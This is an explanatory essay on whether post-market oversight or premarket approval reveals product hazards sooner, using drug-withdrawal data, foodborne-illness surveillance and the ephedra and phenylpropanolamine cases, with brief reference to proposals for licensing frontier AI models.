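# Does post-market oversight produce safety knowledge faster than premarket approval?

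## How a hazard becomes known, before and after sale

Governments mostly control hazardous products in one of two ways. Under premarket approval, a firm may not sell a product until a regulator has accepted evidence about its safety. Under post-market oversight, the firm sells first and the regulator monitors the product, with the power to warn buyers, restrict sales or withdraw the product from the market. Makers sometimes choose to withdraw products themselves. In the United States, the standard examples are prescription drugs for premarket approval and dietary supplements for post-market oversight.

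Premarket approval and post-market oversight both produce safety knowledge, meaning evidence good enough to show that a product causes a given harm and roughly how often. People in medicine have long disputed which does so sooner, and the same dispute has more recently arisen over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Several proposals would have a regulator license these models much as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) licenses drugs. *An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines those proposals, starting with what exactly an AI regulator would be copying.

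### Approval and oversight in practice

Approval regulation, as Carpenter and Ezell define it, lets a regulator make a firm test its product and use the results to decide whether the firm may go ahead. Many rules do only part of this. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, made some AI developers report test results to the government but gave nobody a veto over release. The veto adds to safety knowledge because regulators usually want more proof than firms would want for themselves, so firms run tests they would otherwise skip.

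Almost every regulatory system combines premarket approval with post-market oversight. After approving a drug, regulators inspect factories, order further trials, rewrite labels, and collect adverse event reports, which are notices that someone came to harm after using a product, whether or not the product caused it. Some products that don't need approval still face requirements before sale. According to the FDA's guide for consumers, the agency does not approve dietary supplements, but a firm must notify it at least 75 days before selling a supplement that contains certain ingredients new to the American market since October 1994. Food needs no approval, but new food additives do. For medical devices, the requirements depend on risk. A mechanical heart valve generally needs full approval, while dialysis equipment need only be shown to be substantially equivalent to something already legally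 on sale. Most makers of tongue depressors and similar low-risk items need not notify the agency.

So the practical question is usually how much evidence a society demands before sale and how hard it looks afterwards.

### What "faster" can mean

People who say that one arrangement finds hazards faster may mean any of four things. Three are measures of calendar time: the time until the first signal (a pattern in reports or data that suggests a hazard and calls for investigation), the time until firm knowledge, and the time until somebody acts. The fourth is the number of people harmed before each of those moments, which is probably the measure a patient would care about and the one researchers can least often supply.

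The largest collection of launch, first-report and withdrawal dates is in *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016). They searched the medical literature and regulators' records for drugs that firms or governments withdrew between 1953 and 2013, and recorded each drug's launch, the first published report of its harm and its first withdrawal anywhere.

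| Median interval | All 462 drugs | Drugs launched after 1960 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch to first published report of the harm | 8 years | 4 years |
| First report to first withdrawal | 6 years | 3 years |
| Launch to first withdrawal | 18 years | 10 years |

(The rows do not add up because they are medians of skewed intervals.) Drugs whose harms surfaced quickly did not leave the market any faster once the reports were out. A system can therefore get much better at producing safety signals while suspect drugs stay on sale for about as long as before.

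The table does not record when a hazard was firmly established, and often it never was. For 330 of the 462 drugs, the best evidence available before withdrawal was case reports, in which doctors describe individual patients, so regulators and firms acted on suspicion. This became less common over time. Case reports were the basis for 85% of withdrawals among drugs launched in the 1950s and 35% among those launched from 2000 to 2008, though only 26 drugs fall in the later group. Countries also acted unevenly, with 43 of the drugs withdrawn worldwide and 179 withdrawn in only one country. Some of those 179 may never have been sold in many other countries, but this could not be checked.

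A safety signal can also go years without being confirmed or ruled out. Loke, Mattishent and Navaneetharaja (2024), in *New Adverse Drug Reaction Signals from 2017 to 2021*, collected 56 suspected new drug reactions that researchers had published after running statistics on databases of adverse event reports. They looked for follow-up studies and found none that confirmed any of the 56. In earlier work the same group had followed 63 published case reports, and 52 of those had received no detailed evaluation almost six years later. Regulators may have checked some of these privately, since Loke and colleagues searched only PubMed and Google Scholar, but a doctor reading the literature still couldn't tell which reactions were real.

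Onakpoya and colleagues say they do not know how many people were harmed. That number can easily reverse a judgment based only on how long a regulator took to act. Suppose a product harms 1 user in 10,000. If ten million people use it in its first year and the regulator withdraws it at the end of that year, a thousand people are harmed. If ten thousand new people a year try a different product with the same flaw, and the regulator takes ten years to notice, ten people are harmed.

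### From exposure to action

After a product goes on sale, finding and dealing with a hazard takes several steps. The first is exposure, meaning how many people, doses or uses the product has had, or how many conversations in the case of an AI model. Someone then has to recognise that a user has been harmed and report it to the maker or a regulator. Someone also has to attribute the harm to the product and not to age, bad luck or something else the person took. Finally, a firm or a regulator has to act. If any step fails, either the hazard stays hidden or the product stays on sale with a known hazard.

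Researchers who study food poisoning have measured the early steps in reporting a hazard with unusual care. FoodNet, the American surveillance network for foodborne disease, represents these steps as a pyramid, with everyone who swallows a germ at the base. A case is counted only if the person falls ill and sees a doctor, the doctor sends a specimen to a laboratory, and the laboratory tests for the right organism, finds it, and tells the health department. Each step loses people. *Nontyphoidal Salmonella Infection, Guangdong Province, China, 2012* reports the size of some of these losses: 38.6% of people with diarrhoea sought care, hospitals took samples from 45.3% of the cases they registered, and laboratories tested 29.9% of the samples. Multiplied together, these shares imply that about 5% of cases were tested. Tests that miss the germ and results that nobody passes on would reduce the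 share of cases reported further.

The share of illnesses that surveillance misses depends heavily on how sick people get. Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, estimated that about 39 *Salmonella* illnesses occur for each one that a laboratory confirms. The ratio is 1.5 for *Salmonella* patients ill enough to be in hospital and 1.7 for severe *Listeria* infection, which reaches the blood or the brain. For *Clostridium perfringens*, a bacterium whose cases they could count only through reported outbreaks, they estimated about 889,000 illnesses a year from 811 confirmed cases, with an uncertainty range of 19,000 to 3.1 million.

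Drug reactions often go unreported even when a hospital has recognised them. *Adverse Drug Reactions in a Tertiary Care Emergency Medicine Ward* counted 146 reactions on one ward, of which staff had formally reported two. It also cites a Swedish study in which 14% of serious reactions were reported to the authorities. Epidemiologists sometimes distinguish patients who never seek care from patients whose doctors never file a report, as *Measuring underreporting and under-ascertainment in infectious disease datasets* does. In drug safety, "under-reporting" generally means the share of real harms that never reach the reporting system for either reason.

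The type of harm affects recognition as well as reporting. For the diet drugs in *Post-marketing withdrawal of anti-obesity medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions*, the median time from launch to the first published report of harm was 5.5 years for heart damage and 15 years for drug abuse. Presumably heart damage brings patients to a cardiologist who asks about their medicines, whereas people dependent on a diet pill keep buying it rather than seek treatment.

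Even a laboratory result may not show where an infection came from. A confirmed *Salmonella* infection might have come from food, water, a pet or another person, and Scallan Walter and colleagues had to rely on a structured poll of experts to estimate the share that came from food. With drugs, regulators know roughly which harms to look for. Carpenter and Ezell point out that a new medicine has a manageable number of likely problems in practice, such as liver damage, and that tests and statistics for them already exist. They doubt that the same is true of frontier AI, because nobody can yet list its possible harms with much confidence, let alone estimate their probabilities.

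The last step, withdrawal, can come decades after a hazard is in print. *Delays in the post-marketing withdrawal of drugs*, an earlier study of 95 drugs with attributed deaths, found that the longest gap between a first reported death and a withdrawal was 56 years. The drug was phenobarbital, a sedative and epilepsy treatment, which was linked to a death in a 1929 report and withdrawn in Sweden in 1985. Doctors elsewhere still prescribe it, so part of that delay reflected a judgement that the benefits were worth the risk.

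### The arithmetic of a rare harm

Before sale, a hazard becomes known in far fewer steps. Clinical trial staff know who took the drug and ask each of them about their health on a schedule. If the trial has a control group, staff can also see how often the same problems occur without the drug. But trials are small. For long-term treatments of conditions that are not life-threatening, the FDA's *Premarketing Risk Assessment* (2005) recommends that about 1,500 people take the drug before approval, 300 to 600 of them for six months and 100 for a year.

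The rule of three gives the limits of such numbers. If none of *n* users suffers a harm, one can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/*n*. The rule follows from the chance that all *n* users escape a harm that strikes a fraction *p* of users. That chance is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−*np*) when *p* is small. Setting it at 5% makes *np* equal to the natural logarithm of 20, or almost exactly 3. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule, for *n* above 30, to surgeons reporting keyhole operations with no complications.

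By the rule of three, if none of the FDA's 1,500 people show a harm, its rate could still be 1 in 500. For harms that take a year of use to appear, the FDA's number is 100, and seeing no cases in that group rules out only rates above 3 in 100. A harm that struck 2% of people after a year would have a 13% chance of not appearing among those 100. The FDA has sometimes asked for more people. When it declined to approve the antibiotic solithromycin, it suggested a study of about 9,000 patients to rule out serious liver injury at a rate of about 1 in 3,000. The rule of three gives the same sample size, which is very large for a trial of a pneumonia antibiotic.

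If a harm affects 1 user in 10,000, a trial that gives the product to 3,000 people will produce 0.3 cases on average, and the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−0.3), about 26%. Roughly three in four such trials would produce no cases, and their organisers could conclude only that the rate is below 1 in 1,000. Most of the others would produce a single case, which proves very little.

If a million people buy the product instead and it harms 100 of them, a 5% reporting rate gives the regulator five reports. Whether five is a lot depends on the background rate, which is how often the same harm occurs in people who never used the product. If that rate is 1 in 10 million, five reports are startling, and someone reading them closely would worry by the second. If it is 1 in 1,000, a thousand of the buyers would have suffered the harm without the product, and 50 of those cases would be reported. The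 regulator would then have 55 reports, compared with 50 for a harmless product.

Nobody can tell 55 reports from the expected 50, because chance alone moves a count of 50 up or down by about seven. The regulator also doesn't know precisely enough what share of illnesses gets reported. A harmless product would generate the same 55 reports if its users reported 5.5% of their illnesses instead of 5%.

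A full count of cases among the million buyers would find 1,100 where the background rate predicts 1,000, an excess about three times what chance usually produces. This is the argument for active surveillance, which means searching health records or usage logs for harms instead of waiting for reports. Even then, the cause would be uncertain, because a 10% excess could arise if buyers were slightly older or sicker than everyone else. A randomised trial would remove that doubt, but it would need about 1.6 million people in each arm to have an 80% chance of telling 1.1 in 1,000 from 1 in 1,000.

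### Does open sale reveal hazards or hide them?

The FDA itself argues that open sale reveals hazards. It accepts in its premarket guidance that some risks will emerge only when tens of thousands or millions of people use a drug, however rigorous the testing was. Its companion *Guidance for Industry*, on monitoring after approval, adds that the mix of patients also changes, to include people with other illnesses who take other medicines. On this view, the market is a very large experiment under real conditions, and every further year of premarket testing delays the most informative data. This is hard to dispute for rare and distinctive harms, or for bad interactions between two drugs that no trial combined.

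The opposing argument is that wider use of a product causes harms without necessarily recording them. Trial staff are assigned to count harms, but a buyer who feels ill may stop taking the product and tell no one. Loke and colleagues stress that report databases have no denominator, because nobody knows how many people took the drug. Carpenter and Ezell also describe an incentive problem, in which a firm already selling its product has less reason to look for bad news than a firm that needs a regulator's permission.

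Much of the disagreement arises because each side is picturing a different sort of harm. Suppose a product doubles the yearly risk of a common illness from 1% to 2%. In a one-year trial with 3,000 people in each arm, there would be about 60 cases against 30, and the difference would almost certainly be detected. If a million people used the product on the open market, it would cause ten thousand extra cases a year, but each doctor would see only one more patient with a common illness that has many other causes, and no single case would prompt a report. Open sale is therefore best at revealing rare, unusual harms and worst at revealing increases in common disease, where the larger toll tends to be.

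### Hazards that nobody found

Comparing how long discovery takes under each regime is an unreliable way to settle the question, because researchers can study only the hazards that somebody eventually found. The four-year median for drugs launched after 1960 covers only drugs whose harms surfaced and led to a withdrawal. A harm that no one ever connected to its drug has no discovery date, so it is missing from the data. A market where people were bad at finding hazards would therefore look fast, because only the easy, quick discoveries would be counted.

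The same problem distorts trends. Onakpoya and colleagues found that the more recently a drug was launched, the sooner the first report of harm appeared, and they suggest better reporting, stricter regulation and larger numbers of users as reasons. These may all have contributed, but their search ended in 2014. A drug launched in 2004 could therefore enter the sample only if its harm was discovered and led to withdrawal within ten years, whereas a drug launched in 1954 had sixty. This cutoff would have shortened the measured intervals for newer drugs even if harms were not being detected any faster.

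Approval creates a selection effect that hurts the regulator's reputation. When a drug poisons volunteers in a trial, the firm abandons it, so that early discovery never appears in any list of withdrawals. The hazards left to find after approval are the ones that trials were too small or too short to catch, so it is not surprising that finding them takes years.

A partial remedy is to follow every product approved in some period, including those that never have a safety problem. Brennan (2017), in *Significant Safety Events Found in a Third of FDA-Approved Drugs, Study Finds*, reported that 32% of 222 new drugs approved from 2001 through 2010 had a withdrawal, a new boxed warning (the most prominent kind on an American label) or an FDA safety communication during a median of 11.7 years. Doernberg, Wallach and colleagues, in *Postmarket Drug Safety−Related Actions*, published in February 2026,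 used the same sort of cohort to test whether a 2007 law that widened the FDA's powers after approval had made it act sooner. Across all 560 drugs, the change in time to first action was not statistically significant, and the estimate was so imprecise that it was consistent with a large speed-up or none. Among drugs that drew an action within five years, the median wait fell from 3.1 years to 1.8, but this comparison leaves out all the other drugs. The share of drugs with an action within five years fell from 20.7% to 14.4%, a drop that narrowly missed significance. It could mean that the later drugs were safer or that the FDA was catching less.

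The share of drugs with a hazard discovered after approval depends on what counts as a discovery. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* found later safety actions for 69.2% of 52 cancer drugs that the FDA had approved early, on preliminary evidence. That is about three times the 23.2% that Doernberg and colleagues found for new drugs in general, but most of the 69.2% consists of additions to the warnings section of the label, which Doernberg and colleagues did not count. Without those, at most 12 of the 52 cancer drugs (23%) had an action, so the gap doesn't show that early approval led to more safety problems. Drugs with no recorded action may be safe, or they may have a hazard that no one has yet recognized in the reports.

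## Ephedra and the dietary supplement market

Unlike prescription drugs, dietary supplements can be sold in the United States without any safety trial, so they are a fairly direct test of post-market oversight on its own. Ephedra, a herbal stimulant that millions of Americans took to lose weight, is the best-documented case. The FDA first warned the public about it in 1993 and banned it from supplements in 2004.

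### What the 1994 law changed

The Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994 made vitamins, minerals, herbs and similar products a special category of food. It also excluded supplement ingredients from the legal definition of a food additive, so they do not need the approval that new additives do. The Congressional Research Service, in *Regulation of Dietary Supplements* (2014), notes that the law presumes an ingredient safe if firms sold it in American supplements before 15 October 1994. A firm using such an ingredient needs records of that earlier sale but no evidence of safety. There is no official list of these older ingredients.

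Once a supplement is on sale, the FDA bears the burden of proof. To remove it, the agency must show a "significant or unreasonable risk of illness or injury" when people use the product as its label recommends. The FDA can go to court against one product or write a rule against an ingredient. The Secretary of Health can also declare an "imminent hazard", but no Secretary had done so by 2003.

In that year Marcia Crosse, of Congress's audit office (the GAO), set out how the FDA's powers differed between products. Crosse (2003), in *Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedra*, gave a comparison that included these three groups:

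| Product, as of 2003 | Does each product need approval? | Must firms register each product? | Must firms report injuries? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dietary supplements | No | No | No |
| Non-prescription drugs sold under a "monograph" | No | Yes | No |
| Drugs sold under a new drug application, including all prescription drugs | Yes | Yes | Yes |

A monograph is an FDA standard for an ingredient, and a drug that keeps to it needs no approval of its own.

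### The first reports

Ephedra, or *ma huang*, contains ephedrine and several related stimulants, the ephedrine alkaloids, which raise blood pressure and heart rate. Pharmacologists knew this long before ephedra diet pills appeared. Wolfe (2003) reports in *Ephedra* that the FDA had banned non-prescription drugs combining synthetic ephedrine with caffeine as early as 1983. Supplement makers then sold much the same mixture in herbal form, often as *ma huang* with guarana, a plant rich in caffeine.

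The FDA's July 1993 warning already mentioned strokes and psychosis. CDC's *Adverse Events Associated with Ephedrine-Containing Products* (1996) describes about 500 injury reports, eight of them deaths, that the Texas health department collected between December 1993 and September 1995. One 35-year-old woman took a supplement at the labelled dose for a month, stopped for a week's holiday, and had a heart attack the day after she started again, though her arteries were normal.

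The Texas investigators also learned why doctors missed such cases. Some patients did not mention the supplement because they did not believe that something "natural" could have made them ill. Others could not have known what they were taking. One product was labeled as having "no side effects" and ginseng as its only ingredient, but a laboratory found 45 mg of ephedrine in each tablet. The recommended dose was five tablets, which contained about eleven times as much ephedrine as the usual dose of an asthma medicine.

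The signal appeared within about two years, but the FDA did not know how many people used ephedra or how often they would have fallen ill without it. The new law had also just made the agency responsible for proving danger. Because ephedra was on sale before October 1994, its makers did not even have to give the 75 days' notice required for new ingredients.

### An 8-milligram limit resting on 13 reports

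In August 1996, more than half of the FDA's Food Advisory Committee concluded that they could not identify a safe level of ephedrine alkaloids and recommended removing supplements containing them from the market. The FDA proposed milder restrictions in June 1997, which would have capped a serving at just under 8 mg of ephedrine alkaloids, limited use to seven days, prohibited combinations with caffeine and other stimulants, and required warnings.

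GAO's *Dietary Supplements* (1999), written at Congress's request, examined the FDA's evidence and criticized much of it. Clinical trials had shown ill effects at 20 mg a dose. To study smaller doses, the FDA had tested products linked to 34 of its more than 800 injury reports. It got sound results below 20 mg in 13 cases and based its 8 mg limit on them. One of the 13 was a suicide attempt, and in three, doctors had said that a supplement was not the cause. The FDA had tested one sample two years after the event, when the recipe might have changed.

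The wider pool of reports was little better. In a random sample of 92, 39% did not give the amount taken and 62% had no medical records. The FDA thought that between 10% and 73% of the reported events might be unrelated to ephedra. Meanwhile, its rules for non-prescription asthma drugs allowed 12.5 to 25 mg of synthetic ephedrine every four hours. The auditors still thought the number and type of reports justified considering some action, but the FDA withdrew the dose and duration limits in April 2000.

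The FDA lacked the knowledge it needed to set a safe dose, and injury reports could not supply it. That requires knowing how many people took each dose without harm, and people who are not harmed do not file reports. Although a dose limit was milder than a ban on the whole ingredient, it needed stronger evidence, because a ban would not have required anyone to defend the figure of 8 mg.

### Judging 140 cases one by one

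The FDA next asked two outside doctors to judge whether ephedra had caused the reported harm. Haller and Benowitz (2000), in *Adverse Cardiovascular and Central Nervous System Events Associated with Dietary Supplements*, reviewed 140 reports the agency received between June 1997 and March 1999. They called a case definite only if the symptoms returned when the person took the product again, or if the symptoms began when the drug should have peaked in the blood and faded as it should have worn off. They rated 31% of the cases as definitely or probably due to ephedra and another 31% as possibly due to it. Of these 87 people, ten died and 13 were left permanently disabled.

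Other reviewers classified reports differently. According to Wolfe, the FDA analysed 140 reports, attributed 22 to ephedra, found supporting evidence in 38 and judged that 72 contained too little information to evaluate. Relias Media's *Risks outweigh benefits of popular dietary, athletic supplement* says that John Hathcock, of a supplement makers' trade group, criticised the criteria for "probable" cases.

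Even with perfect agreement, case review could have shown only that ephedra sometimes caused harm, not how often. UCSF's *Report on dietary supplements containing ephedra makes urgent call for research* (2000), a press release from Haller and Benowitz's university, put the number of users at about 12 million. If 10 in 100,000 adults of their age have a stroke each year, which is about the right order of magnitude, some 2,200 users would have had strokes during the 22-month review even without ephedra. Haller and Benowitz's 87 cases included ten strokes. Haller said that under-reporting was widely believed to be tenfold or more, which would imply at least 100 strokes. A government-commissioned study estimated that fewer than 1% of supplement injuries were reported to the FDA, which would imply more than 1,000. On these estimates, ephedra might have increased strokes among its users by a few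 per cent or by nearly half, and some of the ten could have been coincidence.

That uncertainty allowed the Ephedra Education Council, which ephedra sellers supported, to maintain that the products were safe if people followed the industry's own standards.

In March 2000, the FDA concluded that ephedra supplements posed a "significant public health hazard", but it did not ban them. When a Senate subcommittee pressed the acting commissioner, Lester Crawford, in October 2002, he conceded that the 1994 law already allowed a ban on products with an unreasonable risk at recommended doses. So for at least two and a half years, the FDA believed the hazard was real but doubted it could successfully use its power to ban the supplements. Wolfe, who had petitioned for a ban in 2001, blamed politics for the delay, citing more than $4 million that the largest seller spent lobbying in Texas. The auditors'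 attack on the 1997 proposal probably also contributed, since the FDA had just lost an argument over evidence and had reason to expect another in court.

### The complaints in Metabolife's files

That seller was Metabolife International, whose Metabolife 356 went on sale in 1995. By September 2002 the FDA had about 1,800 reports on ephedra, 322 of them about Metabolife 356, according to the GAO. The company had 14,684 records of telephone calls from May 1997 to July 2002 in which customers described at least one ill effect. It had no duty to report them to the FDA. In 1998 it had told the FDA that no customer had notified it of a serious illness. The records came out in 2002, after the Justice Department intervened.

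Crosse and her colleagues found 92 heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths in the calls, along with 1,079 reports of other events that the FDA classed as serious or potentially serious, such as chest pain and sharp rises in blood pressure. More than a third of the 92 records that gave the caller's age were for people under 30, and 97% of those that gave the dose were for people who had followed the label. Seven reviews, including the company's own, counted between 65 and 107 heart attacks, strokes, seizures and deaths.

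But nobody could do much more than count the records, some of which consisted of a single word. Metabolife had not systematically called customers back, so by 2002 the auditors could not get medical histories. This stage is the clearest example of the FDA lacking the legal power to require reports, and that lack also made the evidence worse. If the firm had been required to report in 1997, FDA staff could have called people within weeks and asked what else they had taken and what their doctors found.

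Other sources of information were scattered too. Poison centres logged 1,428 ill effects from ephedra products in 2002, nearly two-thirds of the number reported to the FDA in ten years. They had no duty to report either. The FDA did not have one database for all supplement complaints until June 2003.

### RAND's review and the ban

The government then asked the research organisation RAND to review the evidence. Shekelle, Hardy and colleagues, in *Efficacy and Safety of Ephedra and Ephedrine for Weight Loss* (2003), pooled the controlled trials of ephedra and synthetic ephedrine. People taking the stimulants lost about 0.9 kg a month more than people taking a placebo, but their odds of palpitations, stomach upsets and psychiatric symptoms such as anxiety were 2.2 to 3.6 times as high. No trial recorded a death, heart attack or stroke, but the trials together covered only a few thousand people.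 By the rule of three, that is too few to rule out harms rarer than about 1 in 1,000, and Shekelle and colleagues drew no conclusion about them.

RAND also reviewed more than 18,000 case reports, most of them from one manufacturer. It counted a case as a "sentinel event" only if there was a documented injury, proof that the person had taken the stimulant within the previous 24 hours, and an investigation that had excluded other causes. Five of 84 deaths met these criteria. Half of the sentinel events involved apparently healthy people under 30. Still, RAND found that the evidence did not conclusively link ephedra to death or other grave illness. It recommended a case-control study, in which researchers start with people who have had, say, a stroke and compare what they had been taking with what similar healthy people took.

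Steve Bechler, a pitcher for the Baltimore Orioles, died in February 2003, and ephedra received part of the blame. Retailers began to drop ephedra products, and some manufacturers stopped making them because they could not get liability insurance. A year later, the FDA issued its *Final Rule Declaring Dietary Supplements Containing Ephedrine Alkaloids Adulterated* (2004), which took effect that April.

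The rule depended on the FDA's interpretation of "unreasonable", under which a risk is unreasonable if it outweighs the benefit. The agency therefore had to show that ephedrine alkaloids raise blood pressure, that raised blood pressure causes strokes and heart attacks, and that modest, temporary weight loss was not worth the risk. It did not have to prove that ephedra had injured any particular person, and it used injury reports as supporting evidence. The FDA expressly left open whether the risk was also "significant".

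The evidence against ephedra included a trial in which Boozer and colleagues gave 167 people either ephedra with caffeine or a placebo for six months. The industry often cited the result as proof of safety, but FDA reviewers saw a worrying effect on blood pressure in the same data. Any manufacturer could have run a trial of that size before selling ephedra. The decisive knowledge was therefore mostly of a kind that a premarket rule would have produced, and more than a decade of sales to millions of people added little to it. However, the injuries that occurred during those years made people care. Without them, RAND might never have been commissioned to study ephedra, and regulators might have dismissed a small rise in blood pressure.

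Two manufacturers asked a New Jersey court to suspend the ban, but it declined to do so immediately. A third firm, Nutraceutical, sued in Utah, where a judge ruled in 2005 that the FDA had not proved a risk at 10 mg a day or less. An appeals court reversed that decision in 2006 and accepted the FDA's weighing of risks against benefits. The FDA had held the power to ban unsafe supplements since 1994, but it did not know the extent of that power until the 2006 ruling.

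### Phenylpropanolamine, a similar hazard in a drug

Phenylpropanolamine is one of the ephedrine alkaloids. American firms sold it for decades in over-the-counter cold remedies and diet pills. Starting in 1979, doctors published accounts of brain haemorrhages in people who took it, and a 1990 review gathered 142 case reports of ill effects of all kinds. As with ephedra, nobody could say whether the drug had caused these effects.

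The FDA had an advantage with phenylpropanolamine that it lacked with supplements. A monograph ingredient needs the FDA's recognition that it is safe and effective to stay on sale in the long run, and the agency had put off that decision for the drug because of questions about stroke risk. In 1992 the FDA and the manufacturers agreed that a proper study was needed. The manufacturers paid for the study, called the Hemorrhagic Stroke Project, through their trade association, and researchers at Yale ran it.

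For *Phenylpropanolamine and the Risk of Hemorrhagic Stroke* (2000), Kernan, Viscoli and colleagues recruited 702 people aged 18 to 49 who had had a brain haemorrhage, from 43 hospitals between 1994 and 1999. They found 1,376 controls of the same sex and similar age by dialling random telephone numbers in the same areas. Interviewers asked patients what they had taken shortly before the stroke, and controls what they had taken before a matching date. Starting from the strokes made the study possible, because haemorrhages at that age affect fewer than 1 person in 10,000 a year. A study that followed users until they had strokes would have needed millions of people to see as many.

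Six of the 702 patients had taken a diet pill containing phenylpropanolamine, against one of the 1,376 controls. All seven were women. The raw odds of stroke were about 12 times as high for users, and after adjustment for smoking, high blood pressure and other differences, the odds ratio for women was 16.6 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 182). One more user among the controls would have halved the raw ratio. For cold remedies, the adjusted ratio was 1.2, which could easily have been chance. The study showed fairly convincingly that the diet pills were dangerous, but the size of the danger remained very uncertain.

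That evidence was enough for the FDA to act against phenylpropanolamine, a drug used in diet pills. FDA scientists estimated that it was causing 200 to 500 strokes a year in people under 50, and in November 2000 the agency asked firms to stop selling it, which they did. Kernan's paper appeared immediately before Haller and Benowitz's in the same issue of the *New England Journal of Medicine*.

The Yale interviewers had also asked about ephedra. Morgenstern, Viscoli and colleagues (2003), in *Use of Ephedra-containing Products and Risk for Hemorrhagic Stroke*, found an odds ratio of 1.0, with an interval from 0.3 to 3.1. Above 32 mg a day, the ratio was 3.6, with an interval from 0.7 to 18. The data did not show an increased risk, but they could not exclude a threefold increase. So when the FDA banned ephedra, the best controlled evidence on whether it caused haemorrhagic stroke was inconclusive,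 and its defenders could reasonably hold that against the agency. The study did not address heart attacks or strokes from clots.

Comparing ephedra with phenylpropanolamine does not show that premarket approval produces safety knowledge faster than post-market oversight. Both stimulants were on sale while doctors accumulated case reports, and at least 20 years passed between the first published reports of strokes in phenylpropanolamine users and a measurement of the risk. Phenylpropanolamine's makers needed something from the FDA, so they paid for a study that could have gone against them, and its results did. Ephedra's makers had nothing to gain from a large safety study, and the agency had to build its case from complaints.

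### Did mandatory reporting fix it?

Congress responded to the Metabolife case with the Dietary Supplement and Nonprescription Drug Consumer Protection Act of 2006. Since December 2007, the firm named on a supplement's label has had to send the FDA, within 15 business days, any report it receives of a death, hospitalization, life-threatening event or similar serious harm. Firms must keep records of milder complaints for six years and let inspectors see them. The Act imposed similar requirements on makers of monograph drugs, closing the other gap in Crosse's comparison.

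GAO's *Dietary Supplements* (2013) counted 6,307 adverse event reports from 2008 to 2011, 71% of which covered serious events that firms had to report. These mandatory reports rose from 689 in 2008 to 2,040 in 2011, while voluntary reports stayed at about 460 a year. FDA officials attributed the increase to tougher enforcement and fear of lawsuits. Because firms were complying better over time, the increase does not show that supplements were becoming more dangerous.

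The law improved only the reporting from firms to the regulator. A customer still has to suspect the supplement and call the firm, and many tell someone else instead. Poison centres received over 1,000 more reports than the FDA did for 2008 to 2010, and the FDA was still discussing whether it could afford their data. Officials told the auditors that most reports neither prompted nor supported any action, because they contained too little information to establish a cause. The auditors had made the same complaint about the FDA's ephedra reports in 1999.

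Hospital records give a better measure of what the system misses. *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements* (Geller, Shehab and colleagues, 2015) used emergency records from 63 American hospitals, chosen to represent the country, where staff note injuries that the treating doctor attributed to a supplement. From 3,667 cases between 2004 and 2013, it estimated 23,005 visits a year (confidence interval about 18,600 to 27,400) and 2,154 admissions. In 2011, its busiest year of the four, the FDA received 2,480 reports. The two counts don't cover quite the same things, because about a fifth of the visits were by children who had swallowed pills unsupervised, and many older patients had choked on a tablet. Even without the children, there were about seven visits for every report. The hospital figure is presumably too low as well, since it omits anyone whose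 doctor never asked about supplements.

Many of the visits by young adults were for palpitations, chest pain or a racing heart after taking weight-loss and energy products. The same symptoms were seen in the ephedra years, but these visits came in a period that began just as the ephedra ban took effect.

The reformed system faced a serious outbreak in 2013. On 9 September a hospital in Honolulu told Hawaii's health department about seven people with severe hepatitis or liver failure and no evident cause. Investigators soon identified 29 patients, 24 of whom had taken OxyElite Pro, a weight-loss supplement. Its maker, USPlabs, had reformulated it with aegeline, a synthetic version of a compound from an Asian fruit tree. In October the FDA warned the firm that it had never sent the required notice for this new ingredient. In November the agency threatened to use the recall power it had gained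 under the Food Safety Modernization Act, and the firm recalled the product. By early 2014 health officials had identified 97 cases in Hawaii and other states. Of these patients, 47 were hospitalized, three received liver transplants and one died.

The recall came two months after the first alarm, far faster than the eleven years it took with ephedra. But the alarm came from doctors at a hospital that treats much of the state's severe liver disease, where seven unexplained cases in one summer stood out. Patients elsewhere had also been falling ill, but their doctors connected the illnesses with the product only after the news from Hawaii. Even with this cluster, the cause stayed in dispute. Rolf Teschke and other liver specialists later argued that investigators had not properly ruled out other diagnoses in many of the patients. USPlabs had also skipped the one premarket step that the 1994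 law required of it, and nobody noticed until people were ill.

### Safer per user than drugs?

The industry replied to Geller and colleagues that 23,000 visits is a tiny number. The Council for Responsible Nutrition, a trade group, compared it with the roughly 150 million Americans who take supplements, or about one visit a year for every 6,500 users. In 2006, Budnitz, Pollock and colleagues used data from the same hospital network to estimate about 700,000 visits a year for reactions to medicines. Roughly as many Americans take prescription drugs as take supplements, so by this measure supplements are perhaps 30 times safer per user.

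This is a good argument against requiring drug trials for every vitamin pill. It is a much weaker defence of the sale-first system, because the average covers very different products. Most users take something like a multivitamin, so the few risky products have little effect on the average. *The Relative Safety of Ephedra Compared with Other Herbal Products* (Bent et al., 2003) used sales to estimate exposure, which the FDA's reports lacked. Ephedra products made up less than 1% of American herbal sales but accounted for 64% of the ill effects from herbs that poison centres recorded. An average over all supplements in those years would still have looked reassuring.

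The comparison also ignores the benefits of medicines. Insulin and blood thinners send many people to hospital, but they keep many more alive. Doctors also routinely ask about medicines and know their side effects, so they will catch a larger share of drug reactions than of supplement reactions. Specialists who look for supplement injuries find many. Navarro, Barnhart and colleagues (2014) reported that, in a network of American liver centres, supplements' share of the liver injuries caused by medicines and supplements rose from 7% at the start of the study in 2004 to 20% by its end.

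### The position in 2025 and 2026

The laws of 1994 and 2006 still govern the market. The number of supplements on sale grew from about 4,000 in 1994 to 55,000 by 2009, and more recent estimates reach about 100,000. The FDA has asked Congress to make firms list their products with it, but a 2022 Senate bill to that effect did not pass. The political mood has since moved away from tighter control. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., who became Secretary of Health in February 2025, promised before taking office to end what he called the FDA's suppression of vitamins and other natural products. A firm that uses only older ingredients and makes no health claim that requires a notice can still put a new supplement on sale without telling the FDA, so the agency may first hear of the product when somebody is hurt.

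## Rofecoxib and the testing of prescription drugs

Unlike ephedra's makers, Merck had to test its painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in people and win the FDA's approval before selling it. The drug still caused heart attacks for more than five years before Merck withdrew it in 2004. The case is unusually well documented because patients sued and their lawyers obtained Merck's internal files and trial data.

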